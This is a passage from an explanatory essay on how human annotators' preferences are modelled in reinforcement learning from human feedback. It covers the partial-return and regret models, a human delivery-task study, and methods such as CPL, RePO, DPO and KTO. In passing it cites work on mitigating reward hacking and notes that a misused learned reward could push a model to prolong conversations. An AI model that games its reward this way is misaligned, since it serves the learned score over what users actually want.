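|---|---|---|
| 9 | Win, then safe, then loss | Safe, then win and loss tied |
| 11 | Win, then safe, then loss | Win and loss tied, then safe |

Only the regret rankings change when the prize passes 10 and the gamble becomes worth taking. With a prize of 11, an annotator who followed the regret model would rank losing 10 above a safe 0 and equal to winning 11. Few people would make those judgements, even if the model is ideal for a learning algorithm.

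The change in expected return does no better than partial return here. Both actions start in the same state and end the task, so the two models rank the results the same way.

Partial return can in principle still identify the best action if annotators make random errors, because people err less often when the difference in return is larger. Under the logistic formula, annotators would choose the safe action over a win of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and over a win of 11 about once in 60,000. Unlimited data would reveal the difference between these error rates. But the analyst would then be inferring the best action from the exact pattern of people's mistakes, which Knox and colleagues consider undesirable.

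Partial return can also fail when transitions are deterministic. Suppose a direct exit takes one step with a reward of −10, while a detour takes two steps. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −4, and the direct exit is better if each has a reward of −6. Annotators who compare single steps by their reward would choose a detour step over the direct exit in both cases, so their labels would not show which route is better.

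The partial return model fails in two other ways, even when annotators' errors follow the logistic model exactly. First, when segments have equal lengths, as in the corridor, adding a constant to every reward leaves the labels unchanged. Under the regret model, a constant that changes which actions are optimal also changes the labels. Second, when segments are one step long, the discount factor has no effect on partial return, although it can determine which policy is best.

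Knox and colleagues compared the two models with limited data by simulating annotators on 100 randomly generated grid tasks. They generated labels with each model, then fitted that model to its own labels. With 30 labels per task, the regret model led to near-optimal policies in 83 tasks and the partial return model in 73. With 3,000 labels, the figures were 96 and 91. The gap was larger on ten maps with a gamble that won 1,000 or lost 50, where the regret model succeeded on all ten and the partial return model on none. This held even when the simulated annotators could make random errors, because the differences in return were so large that they made almost none for the partial return model to learn from.

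Identifiability in this sense applies to the optimal policies of the task that annotators saw, not to the reward function. In the corridor, a reward of −1 per step and a reward equal to the optimal advantages give every segment the same regret. Even unlimited labels from annotators who follow the regret model therefore cannot rule out the second reward, which fails if the exit moves. The analyst can rule it out by adding an assumption, such as equal reward for a step in either direction.

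### The delivery study

To compare the models with real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task involved a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50, and either ended the episode. Each move cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin added 1 and a roadblock took away 1. The researchers taught people these rewards as dollar amounts, told them to maximise the van's financial outcome, and had them drive it on practice maps. They designed the task so that bad behaviour would be easy to spot but the best move would often be hard to work out.

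Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, usually three moves long. For each pair, they could say that one segment was better, that the two were the same, or that they could not tell. The researchers removed 58 people who did poorly on a test of whether they understood the task, and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. The results therefore come from about a third of the participants, those who were attentive and understood the rewards.

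The regret model predicted the annotators' choices better than the partial return model did. The table shows average cross-entropy loss on held-out choices, where lower is better. The last row is a more flexible model, with weights for each part of regret fitted to the data.

| Model | Loss | Weight on V*(start) | Weight on partial return | Weight on V*(end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
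| Partial return | 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | 0.57 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted weights | 0.55 | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

These differences are modest. A model that always gave the annotator's actual choice a probability of about 56% would have a loss of 0.57, and a loss of 0.62 corresponds to about 54%. Some loss is unavoidable, because any model's loss on an answer of "same" is at least 0.69. The researchers also chose many pairs because the two models disagree on them, so the gap between the models might be smaller on ordinary pairs.

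A more direct test supports the same conclusion. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment in which the van's position improved more, with correlations of at least 0.3. Annotators evidently consider a segment's start and end states as well as the reward inside it.

In the fitted weights, people gave the end state almost the full weight it has in the regret model but the start state only about half, so they did not fully allow for how good or bad the van's position was at the beginning. If the same weights applied in the corridor, an annotator would prefer a robot that walks from cell 3 to cell 1 over one that walks from cell 6 to cell 4 about 60% of the time, only because the first starts closer to the exit. The regret model gives a probability of 50%, since both robots act optimally.

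Knox and colleagues also used each model to infer a reward function from the labels, computed an optimal policy for that function, and scored the policy on the true rewards, with 0 for random driving and 1 for the best possible. With about 180 labels or more, both models' policies always scored above 0.9. With between 18 and 90 labels, the regret model's policies reached 0.9 more often. The model with fitted weights never did better than the regret model on this measure, although it predicted the labels better.

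The partial return model did this well only because the researchers had collected extra data to help it. With only the first 1,437 labels, it led to a score of −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model led to 0.999. The two segments in each of those labeled pairs had the same number of moves before the task ended, so under the partial return model the labels could not show whether a move cost money or earned it. The researchers then added other kinds of pairs, including some in which one segment ended the task sooner. When they removed only these early-ending pairs, the score fell back to −12.7. The failure was therefore mostly a problem of identifiability, since different pairs fixed it without any change in how people judged.

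The study gives good evidence that annotators look beyond the reward inside a segment, but it cannot show that they judge the quality of decisions. The delivery task was deterministic, so the luck term was always 0 and regret was exactly the negative of the change in expected return. Annotators would therefore give the same answers whether they judged the vans by their decisions or by the change in their expected return.

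The researchers also had to teach people the reward function to calculate regret, so the study tested how people apply a goal they have just been taught. The instruction to maximise the van's overall earnings may have encouraged them to think about the rest of its route. Annotators who bring their own goals to an unfamiliar task may have a much vaguer idea of what each position is worth.

### Later evidence on the model's fit

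Several of the same researchers have since treated the two readings as separate models. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2022 data came from a task in which regret and the change in expected return were equal. Their experiments mainly tested whether training and wording can change how people label, but the control groups also provide evidence on how people choose without these interventions.

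In one experiment, people learned about the delivery task and then compared segments from a different game, in which a spaceship tries to reach Earth. Ten people were trained to judge by partial return, and a control group of ten had no training in any preference model. The control group's choices fitted the regret model more closely than the trained group's choices fitted the partial return model. This extends the 2022 finding to a second task, though the groups were small and the new task, like the first, involves no chance.

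Another experiment introduced chance by adding tunnels that moved the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the map, so that a good decision could end badly. Three groups of ten people each answered a differently worded question about which path was better. Neither of the two wordings designed to encourage a particular model moved choices significantly closer to that model, but the wording meant to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return moved them significantly closer to the regret model. This experiment was too small, and too focused on wording, to settle whether people usually judge the decision or the outcome.

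A small robotics study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) also provides evidence against partial return, but it does not support regret in particular. Five volunteers compared animated segments and could see each one's total reward. In some comparisons most of them preferred the segment with the lower total, because behaviour that earns a high reward can look clumsy or indirect. They may have noticed wasted movement, which would increase regret, or they may have cared about something the reward function left out, such as smoothness.

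*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on the 2022 result, without testing it again, to justify simulating preferences between complete runs of a task instead of short segments. For complete runs from the same starting point, the total reward gives the same ranking as the change in expected return, so simulated annotators can use the total without ignoring what happens later. This sensibly avoids a known flaw in partial return, but simulated labels are not evidence of whether people follow the model.

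### Learning a policy without a reward function

Fitting the regret model is harder than fitting the partial return model. Regret depends on V* and Q*, which depend on the reward function the algorithm is trying to learn, so every change to the reward requires new optimal values. To approximate these values, Knox and colleagues prepared 70 policies in advance and calculated how many coins, roadblocks and other features each policy would meet from every state. The value of each policy under any candidate reward is then a weighted sum of these counts, and the highest of the 70 values approximates V*. This works on a small grid, but it requires a suitable set of policies and a list of the features that affect the reward.

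Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid calculating values at all. They use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy earns the task's reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable. A number α sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy π* in this framework chooses among actions at random, giving better actions higher probabilities, and it satisfies

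A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

The advantage of an action is therefore α times the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy takes it. Substituting this into the regret model makes a segment's score α times the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, with later steps discounted. The resulting model contains neither a reward function nor a value function. The algorithm, contrastive preference learning (CPL), adjusts a policy until these scores predict the labels, which in effect makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected segments.

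If a step right in the corridor is 2 worse than a step left in every cell, then with α = 1 and no discounting, the optimal policy steps left with probability 0.88 and right with probability 0.12. Two steps left score 2 × log 0.88, or about −0.25, and two steps right score about −4.25. The difference is 4, so the model gives a probability of 0.98 that the annotator prefers the segment heading for the exit, the same as the original regret model.

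In the original model, an optimal action has a regret of 0, but in CPL's version even the best action has some regret unless the policy is certain to take it. If two routes are equally good, the policy takes each with probability 0.5, and either choice has a regret of 0.69α. The model therefore implies that annotators mark a segment down slightly for passing through a state with two good options, which seems unlikely. The effect shrinks as α gets smaller.

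Learning a policy also avoids a problem with fitting advantages directly, which might produce numbers that are not the optimal advantages of any reward function. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1 in every state, and Hejna and colleagues prove that this constraint makes whatever CPL learns optimal for some reward function. The constraint also prevents the algorithm from adding a constant to every score. Using the identifiability of the regret model, they also prove that CPL finds the optimal policy for the true reward when it has unlimited labels from annotators who follow that model.

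With limited data, many policies can fit the labels equally well, including some that favour actions not found in any segment. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's score by a number between 0 and 1 during training, which favours policies that stay close to the actions in the data.

CPL was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. The main comparison was with P-IQL, which first learns a reward function and then a policy. CPL outperformed the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policy received exact measurements of the scene and each segment appeared in only one comparison. With camera images instead, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally on most tasks, but CPL trained 1.6 times as fast and had less than a quarter as many parameters. The labels in these tests came from a program that estimated regret using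 an expert policy, so the results show that CPL works well if annotators follow the regret model, but not whether they do follow it.

Hejna and colleagues also used human labels for simulated walking and hopping robots. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 comparisons, so they first trained a network to predict which of two whole segments a person would choose, then used it to label more pairs. The table shows the performance of the resulting policies, where higher is better. Preference Transformer learns a reward function with a more flexible network.

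| Robot and data | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, including expert behaviour | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, earlier training runs | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, including expert behaviour | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, earlier training runs | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly the best method on one dataset and clearly the worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels in the second dataset did not follow the regret model closely, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance. If so, CPL can do much worse than its competitors when annotators depart from the model. But the methods also differ in other ways, and four datasets are too few to show how much of the performance difference comes from the preference model.

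CPL also requires the analyst to know how much annotators discount later steps, which would be hard to find out. The analyst doesn't need to know this when both segments consist of a single action from the same state, because discounting then only rescales α. In that case CPL becomes direct preference optimisation, a widely used method for training language models.

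## Regret models in training language models

When annotators compare two complete answers to the same prompt, the regret model usually predicts the same choices as the partial return model. Each answer is a single action from the same start state, the prompt, so V* cancels in the difference between their regrets, as it does for any two segments with the same start state. If the conversation then ends, Q* is the answer's reward. Suppose the best possible answer is worth 10 and the two being compared are worth 7 and 5. Their regrets are 3 and 5, and both models give a probability of 0.88 that the annotator picks the better one.

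The models predict different choices when the conversation continues. Suppose a user makes a vague request. Guessing what they mean is worth 3 immediately, and the best continuation adds 1. Asking a clarifying question is worth 0 immediately, but the best continuation adds 6. An annotator who follows the partial return model picks the guess with probability 0.95, while one who follows the regret model picks the question with probability 0.88.

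The partial return and regret models also differ on unfinished reasoning. If only the final answer to a maths problem earns a reward, every partial solution has a partial return of 0, however promising it looks. The regret model assigns regret to the step that contains the mistake. If two excerpts start at different points, their start values no longer cancel. An excerpt that begins after a fatal mistake already has a low start value, so its regret is small even if it ends in a wrong answer.

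### Fine-tuning as learning an advantage function

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT train the model to maximise the learned reward for each answer separately. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, which ignores rewards from later turns. This is an odd choice for a dialogue, and nobody has explained it. Under the partial return model, developers cannot infer a better value from the labels, because each segment is only one step long.

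The procedure makes more sense if annotators judge by regret. The function fitted to their labels is then the optimal advantage, which includes the value of the best continuation. In the example, the clarifying question has an advantage of 0 if no other answer is better, and the guess has an advantage of −2. A model that picks the answer with the highest advantage at every turn behaves optimally over the whole conversation, for any discount factor. The developers can run the same code and only need to interpret its output differently.

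This could explain how a short-sighted procedure produces far-sighted behaviour, but only if the annotators looked ahead themselves. The evidence that people look ahead comes mostly from the delivery game, where they could see the whole map. Judging how a conversation would go after each of two answers is much harder.

The interpretation also affects how developers can safely use the learned function. If they treated it as a reward and added it up over many turns, its arbitrary constant could teach the model to prolong conversations or cut them short. Choosing the highest-scoring answer at each turn avoids this, because adding the same constant to every score does not change which answer scores highest.

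Language models write answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Knox and colleagues treat the whole answer as one action, because the user responds only when it is complete. In their view, picking tokens in sequence is just a practical way to search an enormous set of possible answers. Other researchers apply regret to the individual steps.

### Regret under the policy that produced the data

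The optimal advantage of an action assumes that everything afterwards goes perfectly. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that real segments often come from imperfect policies. They define the regret of an action as

V*(s) − Q^π(s, a)

where Q^π is the total reward expected after action a if π, the policy that produced the segment, carries on choosing. We can split this into two parts:

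[V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] + [Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a)]

The first bracket is the advantage-based regret, and the second is what the policy is expected to waste later. Stepping left from cell 3 of the corridor has an advantage-based regret of 0, but if the robot's policy wastes two steps on average before reaching the exit, Cho and colleagues give the move a regret of 2.

They introduced the second part because datasets often mix skilled and clumsy policies. Suppose a skilled policy does best by going through one state, while a clumsy one does better through another because it mishandles the first. An algorithm that assumes an optimal policy produced all the data gets contradictory evidence about which state is better, and treats the contradiction as randomness in the environment. Labelling each segment with its policy resolves the contradiction.

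As in contrastive preference learning (CPL), the algorithm learns a policy directly, with a bonus for unpredictable actions. The regret then becomes

−α log π*(a | s) + αD

where D adds up how much π differs from the optimal policy π* in the states it is expected to visit later, with later states discounted. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose every action with the same probability. In the corridor, with α = 1, the optimal policy steps left with probability 0.88. A policy that chose by coin flip would add 0.43 to D for each later step, before discounting. If D is zero, the formula is the one that CPL uses.

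Cho and colleagues compared the methods on the six robot-arm tasks from the CPL study, with four kinds of dataset. Their method had a higher success rate than CPL in 22 of the 24 comparisons, including all 12 with data from a mixture of policies, but it beat P-IQL, which learns a reward function first, in only 14. When they withheld the policy labels and assumed that each policy had been certain to act as it did, performance fell slightly on uniform data and substantially on mixed data. The policy labels therefore seem to help, but a program generated the preferences from estimated regret, whereas a human annotator would have to guess how a robot was going to continue after the clip ended.

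### How RePO scores an answer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward function. To score an answer, it divides the answer's probability under the model being trained by its probability under a frozen reference model, then multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by α. It puts the difference between the two answers' scores into the logistic formula.

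Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, add a regret term to this score. In their method, regret-based preference optimisation (RePO), the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. The behaviour policy μ is the model that wrote the answer. The regret of a step is

V*(text so far) − Q^μ(text so far, next step)

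"Optimal" here refers to the policy that earns the most reward after paying a penalty for departing from the reference model. Kim and colleagues prove that the negative of the regret, which serves as the step's score, equals

α [log(π*(next step) / π_ref(next step)) − D]

The logarithm is DPO's score for the step. D again measures how far the behaviour policy is expected to deviate from the optimal one, here over the rest of the answer. Training uses the current model in place of π*.

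Calculating D exactly would require sampling many continuations from the behaviour policy at every point in every answer. RePO instead uses the one continuation that already exists. For each later token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the current model's probability to the behaviour policy's. The average of these logarithms estimates −D on a scale that does not grow with the length of the answer.

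Suppose α = 1 and the next token has a probability of 0.3 under the current model and 0.2 under the reference model. DPO's score for it is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The current model gives the two remaining tokens probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and the behaviour policy gave them 0.5 and 0.6. The average log ratio of the current model's probabilities to the behaviour policy's is about −0.46, so the token's total score is about −0.05. The total is lower than the DPO score because the text after the token is less likely under the current model than under the behaviour policy.

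If the behaviour policy's probabilities are unknown, a variant called RePO_det assumes that the policy gave probability 1 to each token it wrote. The token's score then falls to −0.65.

In effect, RePO is DPO with a different offset for each pair and much more weight on the end of the answer. The reference model and the behaviour policy do not change during training, so they only shift a pair's score by a constant. Training changes the probability the model gives to each token, and in RePO every token counts once in its own right and again in the average for each token before it. In an answer of 100 tokens, the first has a weight of 1, the fiftieth about 1.7 and the last about 6.2. In a maths solution, the tokens with the most weight usually include the result.

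### Results against DPO and KTO

RePO's strongest competitor was KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which learns from ratings of single answers and is based on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. The table compares the three methods on models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The first two tests measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a fixed set of answers. The other three measure accuracy in maths, averaged over five runs with random sampling.

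| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 1.7B | 25.8 | 38.9 | 43.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K | 1.7B | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 4B | 87.7 | 91.7 | 89.4 |
| MATH | 1.7B | 48.9 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| MATH | 4B | 56.3 | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| Minerva | 1.7B | 15.1 | 16.4 | 20.5 |
| Minerva | 4B | 24.6 | 26.8 | 21.7 |

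RePO beat DPO in nine of the ten maths comparisons that Kim and colleagues ran this way, but KTO beat RePO in eight of the ten, including all five with the larger model. RePO had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2 at both model sizes.

The comparison also favoured RePO. In the maths experiments, Kim and colleagues tuned only RePO, settling on a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend the higher rate for KTO, which won most of the maths comparisons at a tenth of it. DPO's results varied widely. With the 4B model and no random sampling, it scored 56.7 on MATH in the main comparison, below the model's 61.2 before training. In a later experiment in the same paper, it scored 63.7, close to RePO's 65.5.

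### Labels without annotators

Kim and colleagues justify RePO with the argument that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what could have been done instead. They cite psychological research on mental simulation and counterfactual thinking. RePO depends on this justification more than the earlier method would, because adding a token to a text involves no chance. As they acknowledge, an algorithm learning from text therefore cannot mistake a bad policy for bad luck in the environment.

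No human annotators took part in Kim and colleagues' experiments. An appendix describes two sources of labels. For general questions, four language models answered each of 16,000 prompts, and another model, GPT-5-mini, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The answer with the highest average rating was labeled preferred, and one of the other three, chosen at random, was labeled rejected. GPT-5-mini was instructed to evaluate each answer separately, so the task did not require comparing an answer with its alternatives.

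For maths, a model wrote eight solutions to each problem and a program checked the final answers. Every preferred solution had a correct answer and every rejected one had an incorrect answer, so the labels depend only on the outcome. They favour a solution that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel over a careful one with a slip in the last line, though an annotator who cared about the quality of each step might choose the careful one. If RePO does well on these labels, the reason cannot be that it describes how a person chose between solutions.

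Another experiment was meant to show that RePO has a human bias built in. Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse, reasoning that people are pessimistic about incomplete reasoning. Adding these pairs to the training data raised DPO's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.6% to 77.7% with the smaller model, but left RePO's almost unchanged at about 80%. Models trained with RePO may well have already learned what the extra pairs add. But the pairs train a model to value the end of a solution, and RePO's weighting of late tokens does this without any theory of human judgement.

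### KTO and prospect theory

KTO borrows from prospect theory, a better-tested theory in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra dollar gained or lost matters less the further the result is from that point. Tversky and Kahneman's typical participant valued a gain of x dollars at x^0.88 and a loss of the same size at −2.25 × x^0.88. Winning $100 is then worth about 58 and losing $100 about −130.

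KTO needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer. It gives the answer the same kind of score as DPO, the log-ratio r between the current and reference models, and compares r with a reference point z, the average score of the answers the current model might give. The value of an answer is

- λ_D σ(β(r − z)) for a thumbs-up
- λ_U σ(β(z − r)) for a thumbs-down

where σ is the logistic function, β controls how quickly the value levels off, and the two λs set the weight of good and bad examples. Training maximises the average value.

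Ethayarajh and colleagues kept little of the original theory. They replaced its power curve, which made training unstable, with the logistic function. They left out its probability weighting because people never see the full range of answers a model might give. They also set both λs to 1 by default, which removes loss aversion, and found that giving good examples slightly more total weight usually worked best. When they made bad examples count twice as much as good ones, close to the ratio of 2.25 measured for money, accuracy on a set of varied reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%.

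The two parts of prospect theory that KTO keeps, the reference point and the levelling-off, do help. On GSM8K, KTO scored 53.5% against 40.0% for DPO with the same starting model and data. KTO's score fell to 49.5% without the reference point, and to 42.5% when a curve like DPO's replaced its S-shaped one. But both parts also have statistical explanations. The logistic curve is flat at both ends, so an example whose scaled score β(r − z) is 4 has about 7% as much influence on training as one at the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that examples this far out on the wrong side may be mislabelled, so the curve reduces the effect of noise on the model.

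Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down without any psychology. They train a classifier to tell good answers from bad ones, using the answer's score as its output. They prove that the classifier's loss is always greater than DPO's loss on the same pairs, so reducing the classifier's loss limits DPO's. If a good answer scores 3 and a bad one 1, DPO's loss is 0.13 and the classifier's is 1.36. Subtracting 2 from both scores leaves DPO's loss unchanged but reduces the classifier's to 0.63, a much tighter limit. This shift serves the same purpose as KTO's reference point. With it, the classifier performed about as well as DPO and KTO on paired data. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) likewise derives KTO for a two-way classifier and describes it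 as a variant of logistic regression.

The evidence from human labels is mixed. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on data that included Anthropic-HH, a large set of human comparisons. Jung and colleagues found that on Anthropic-HH alone, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO did. Neither result shows whether annotators think as prospect theory describes, because both measure the quality of the trained model rather than how well the theory predicts annotators' choices. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves write that a value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text. If benchmark success revealed how annotators judge, RePO's experiments would support regret on some tests and prospect theory on others, even though the machine-made labels were the same.

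In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restore the probability weighting that KTO left out. They assume that people distort the probabilities of a model's outputs in the same way as those of monetary prizes, and adjust training to ignore some tokens on that basis. With suitable data, models trained this way on a fixed set of answers followed instructions as well as models trained on fresh answers of their own. In maths, where a program checks the results and they call human utility "seemingly irrelevant", the adjustment also let them collect new answers up to 64 times less often without losing accuracy. Since no person judges those answers, the benefit, at least in maths, probably comes from steadier training rather than from correcting for human perception.

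## Whether advantage-based regret is psychological regret

Advantage-based regret and psychological regret coincide in one special case, in which regret has no effect on what people choose. The RePO paper defends a formula built from V* and Q* by citing research on how people imagine alternatives, and the shared word "regret" makes that step seem natural. Knox and colleagues relate their definition to von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory. They did not take it from the psychology of regret, and they cite neither Bell nor Loomes and Sugden.

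An exact comparison of the two requires an example with randomness. In this one, cell 5 of the corridor has a hatch, and the exit is back in cell 0. Using the hatch costs 1, like any step, and drops the robot into cell 1 or cell 6 with equal probability. From cell 1, the exit is one step away. From cell 6, the robot's best option is to step back to cell 5 and try the hatch again. V* is then −4 in cell 5 and −5 in cell 6, since the hatch is worth −1 + (−1 − 5)/2 = −4. Walking from cell 5 to the exit is worth −5, so the hatch is the better choice.

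### The linear special case

Let u be what an action brings in one state of the world: the reward plus the V* of the cell where the robot ends up. Q* is the average of u for the action taken, and V* is the same average for the best action. Therefore

V* − Q* = p₁(u*₁ − u₁) + p₂(u*₂ − u₂) + …

where p₁ is the probability of state 1 and u*₁ is what the best action would have brought in it. This is Loomes and Sugden's sum for the best action against the action taken, with φ(d) = d. A robot that walks left from cell 5 ends up 3 worse than if the hatch had dropped it into cell 1, and 1 better than if the hatch had dropped it into cell 6. The average is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is also V* − Q* for walking.

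Advantage-based regret is the special case of regret theory in which φ is linear and the comparator is the optimal action. Someone who judges single actions this way therefore ranks them as a person without regret would.

More kinds of regret fall under this special case than one might expect. Zeelenberg and colleagues propose a formula that adds weighted terms for expected regret and expected disappointment to an option's expected utility. They measure regret by the plain difference between two results, and assume that it weighs more than rejoicing. That asymmetry sounds as if it should make people cautious, but it cancels when they choose between two options. If each unit of regret costs r and each unit of rejoicing is worth j, then for a positive difference d

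φ(d) = d + jd + rd = (1 + j + r)d

and a negative difference gives the same expression. Every dollar that a person would rejoice over after choosing A is a dollar they would regret after choosing B. In Zeelenberg and colleagues' example with five equally likely states, either choice exposes the person to $250 of regret and $250 of rejoicing in total. They suggest that anticipated emotions could break the tie between the two options, but under their own formula the tie remains unless regret grows out of proportion to the gap.

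A linear φ changes a preference model only by multiplying every score in the logistic formula. With j = r = 0.5, the scores double, so an annotator choosing between options whose original scores differ by 1 picks the better one 88% of the time instead of 73%. This annotator would look unusually consistent to an analyst. Knox and colleagues leave the noise level out of their formula because rescaling the reward has the same effect, so an analyst cannot tell from the labels whether an annotator feels strong regret of this kind or makes few mistakes.

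### Advantage plus luck

The change in expected return over one step is r + V*(s′) − V*(s). Adding and subtracting Q* splits it in two:

r + V*(s′) − V*(s) = [Q*(s, a) − V*(s)] + [r + V*(s′) − Q*(s, a)]

The first bracket is the optimal advantage and the second is the luck term. Summed over a segment, this gives

change in expected return = sum of optimal advantages + sum of luck terms

Three things can happen to a robot in cell 5 that either uses the hatch or walks left:

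| Result | Optimal advantage | Luck | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatch drops it into cell 1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Hatch drops it into cell 6 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| It walks to cell 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Luck can also hide a mistake. Suppose the robot drops into cell 1 and then steps the wrong way, to cell 2. Its advantages sum to −2 and its luck to +2, so the change in expected return is 0, the same as for a robot that walks from cell 3 to cell 1 without mistakes or luck.

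The luck term is the difference between a result and its average, and disappointment theory applies its function D to the same difference. With a linear D, the luck term therefore has the form of disappointment when it is negative and of elation when it is positive. It averages to zero over the action's possible results. Before the hatch opens, drops worth +2 and −2 are equally likely, so a person who rates the hatch by its expected change in return gives it 0. This is also the hatch's optimal advantage, so the two models are the same at that moment.

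An annotator usually watches the clip after the outcome is settled, when the luck is either +2 or −2. When asked to compare the drop into cell 6 with the walk to cell 4, an annotator who follows the advantage-based model picks the drop 73% of the time, while one who follows the change in expected return picks it 27% of the time.

An annotator's sensitivity to luck would point to disappointment only if luck had a weight above 1. Someone who feels nothing and only counts where the robot ended up already gives luck a weight of 1. If disappointment lowers a result's value to them by a further δ for each unit it falls below Q*, and elation raises it by δ for each unit above, a result worth u feels like u + δ(u − Q*), and luck gets a weight of 1 + δ.

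### Before and after the draw

Advantage-based regret is fully determined once the robot has acted, whereas people anticipate psychological regret before they choose and feel it when they learn what happened.

The drop into cell 6 has an advantage-based regret of 0, since the hatch was the best action. A person in the robot's place would still be 1 worse off than if they had walked, which is a reason for psychological regret. They would also be 2 worse off than the hatch's average, which is a reason for disappointment. An annotator who hears the word "regret" could reasonably take it to mean any of these three quantities.

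### Which alternative counts

In regret theory, the comparator is the option a person turned down, whereas the advantage-based definition uses the best available action, which may not appear in either of the clips shown to the annotator.

With a linear φ, comparing two actions from the same state directly gives the same result as comparing each with the best action. The chatbot answers worth 7 and 5, with regrets of 3 and 5 against a best answer worth 10, differ by 2 either way. With a squared φ, the direct comparison gives 2² = 4, while the comparison through the best answer gives 5² − 3² = 16. If the best answer were worth 8, the second figure would be 3² − 1² = 8. An analyst who believes φ is curved therefore has to know which alternative the annotator is thinking of and how good it is.

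Both kinds of regret depend on which options are available, but in different ways. Without the hatch, a robot walking from cell 5 to cell 4 and one walking from cell 3 to cell 2 are both acting optimally, and the advantage-based model gives each clip a 50% chance of being the annotator's choice. With the hatch, walking from cell 5 is 1 worse than the optimal action, so the model gives the other clip a 73% chance, although neither clip has changed. Adding a bad action doesn't change these probabilities, because it leaves V* the same, but in Quiggin's version of regret theory a bad option can matter a great deal, as the wild gamble did.

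### Curvature and pairing

Suppose one taxi driver always takes a route that is a minute slower than the best one. Another takes a shortcut that is as fast as the best route on nine days out of ten and ten minutes slower on the tenth. Counting a minute as 1, both drivers have an advantage-based regret of 1, so the model predicts that annotators will split evenly between them. A passenger whose φ squares differences compares the routes day by day. The shortcut is a minute better on nine days out of ten and nine minutes worse on the tenth, for a score of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 81 = −7.2, so the passenger strongly prefers the route that is always a minute slower.

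Replacing the linear φ with a curved one would not be enough to repair the model, because regret theory concerns a single choice and has no rule for adding up regrets over a sequence. The advantage-based model treats one mistake of 4 the same as two mistakes of 2. Squaring each mistake before adding gives 16 and 8, while adding first and then squaring gives 16 in both cases. An analyst would have to decide which calculation better describes people.

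Regret theory also requires information that the usual description of a task leaves out. Knox and colleagues, like most reinforcement learning researchers, specify the probabilities of the next state separately for each action. These probabilities don't determine where the hatch would have dropped a robot that chose to walk. Suppose cell 5 had a second hatch with the same odds as the first. If the two hatches always led to the same cell, the robot would have no reason to regret choosing one over the other. If they always led to opposite cells, the robot would have been 4 better off with the other hatch half of the time. In both cases, each hatch has the same probabilities, and V* − Q* is 0 whichever hatch the robot picks.

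Advantage-based regret doesn't need this information because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, however the results are paired. When φ is curved, the choice can depend on the pairing, as it did among the three options that each paid 1, 2 or 3.

### What the annotator has to know

An annotator who judges the hatch by its advantage needs to know the odds, the value of each cell where the robot might land, and the value of the best alternative, but a clip shows only one landing. Psychological regret requires less general knowledge, but the annotator must know what the other option would have given on this occasion. Disappointment requires only an expectation, which may be inaccurate.

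Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided the problem in one experiment by doing the calculation for people. They displayed the best possible score from a segment's start and the best score still possible after its moves, and called the difference the "opportunity cost". This is arguably a better name than "regret", because a person can calculate the opportunity cost of a decision without feeling anything about it or waiting to see how it turns out. When they later trained people to calculate regret themselves, they taught the change in expected return, which is simpler and gives the same answers in a task without chance.

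### Whose mistake it is

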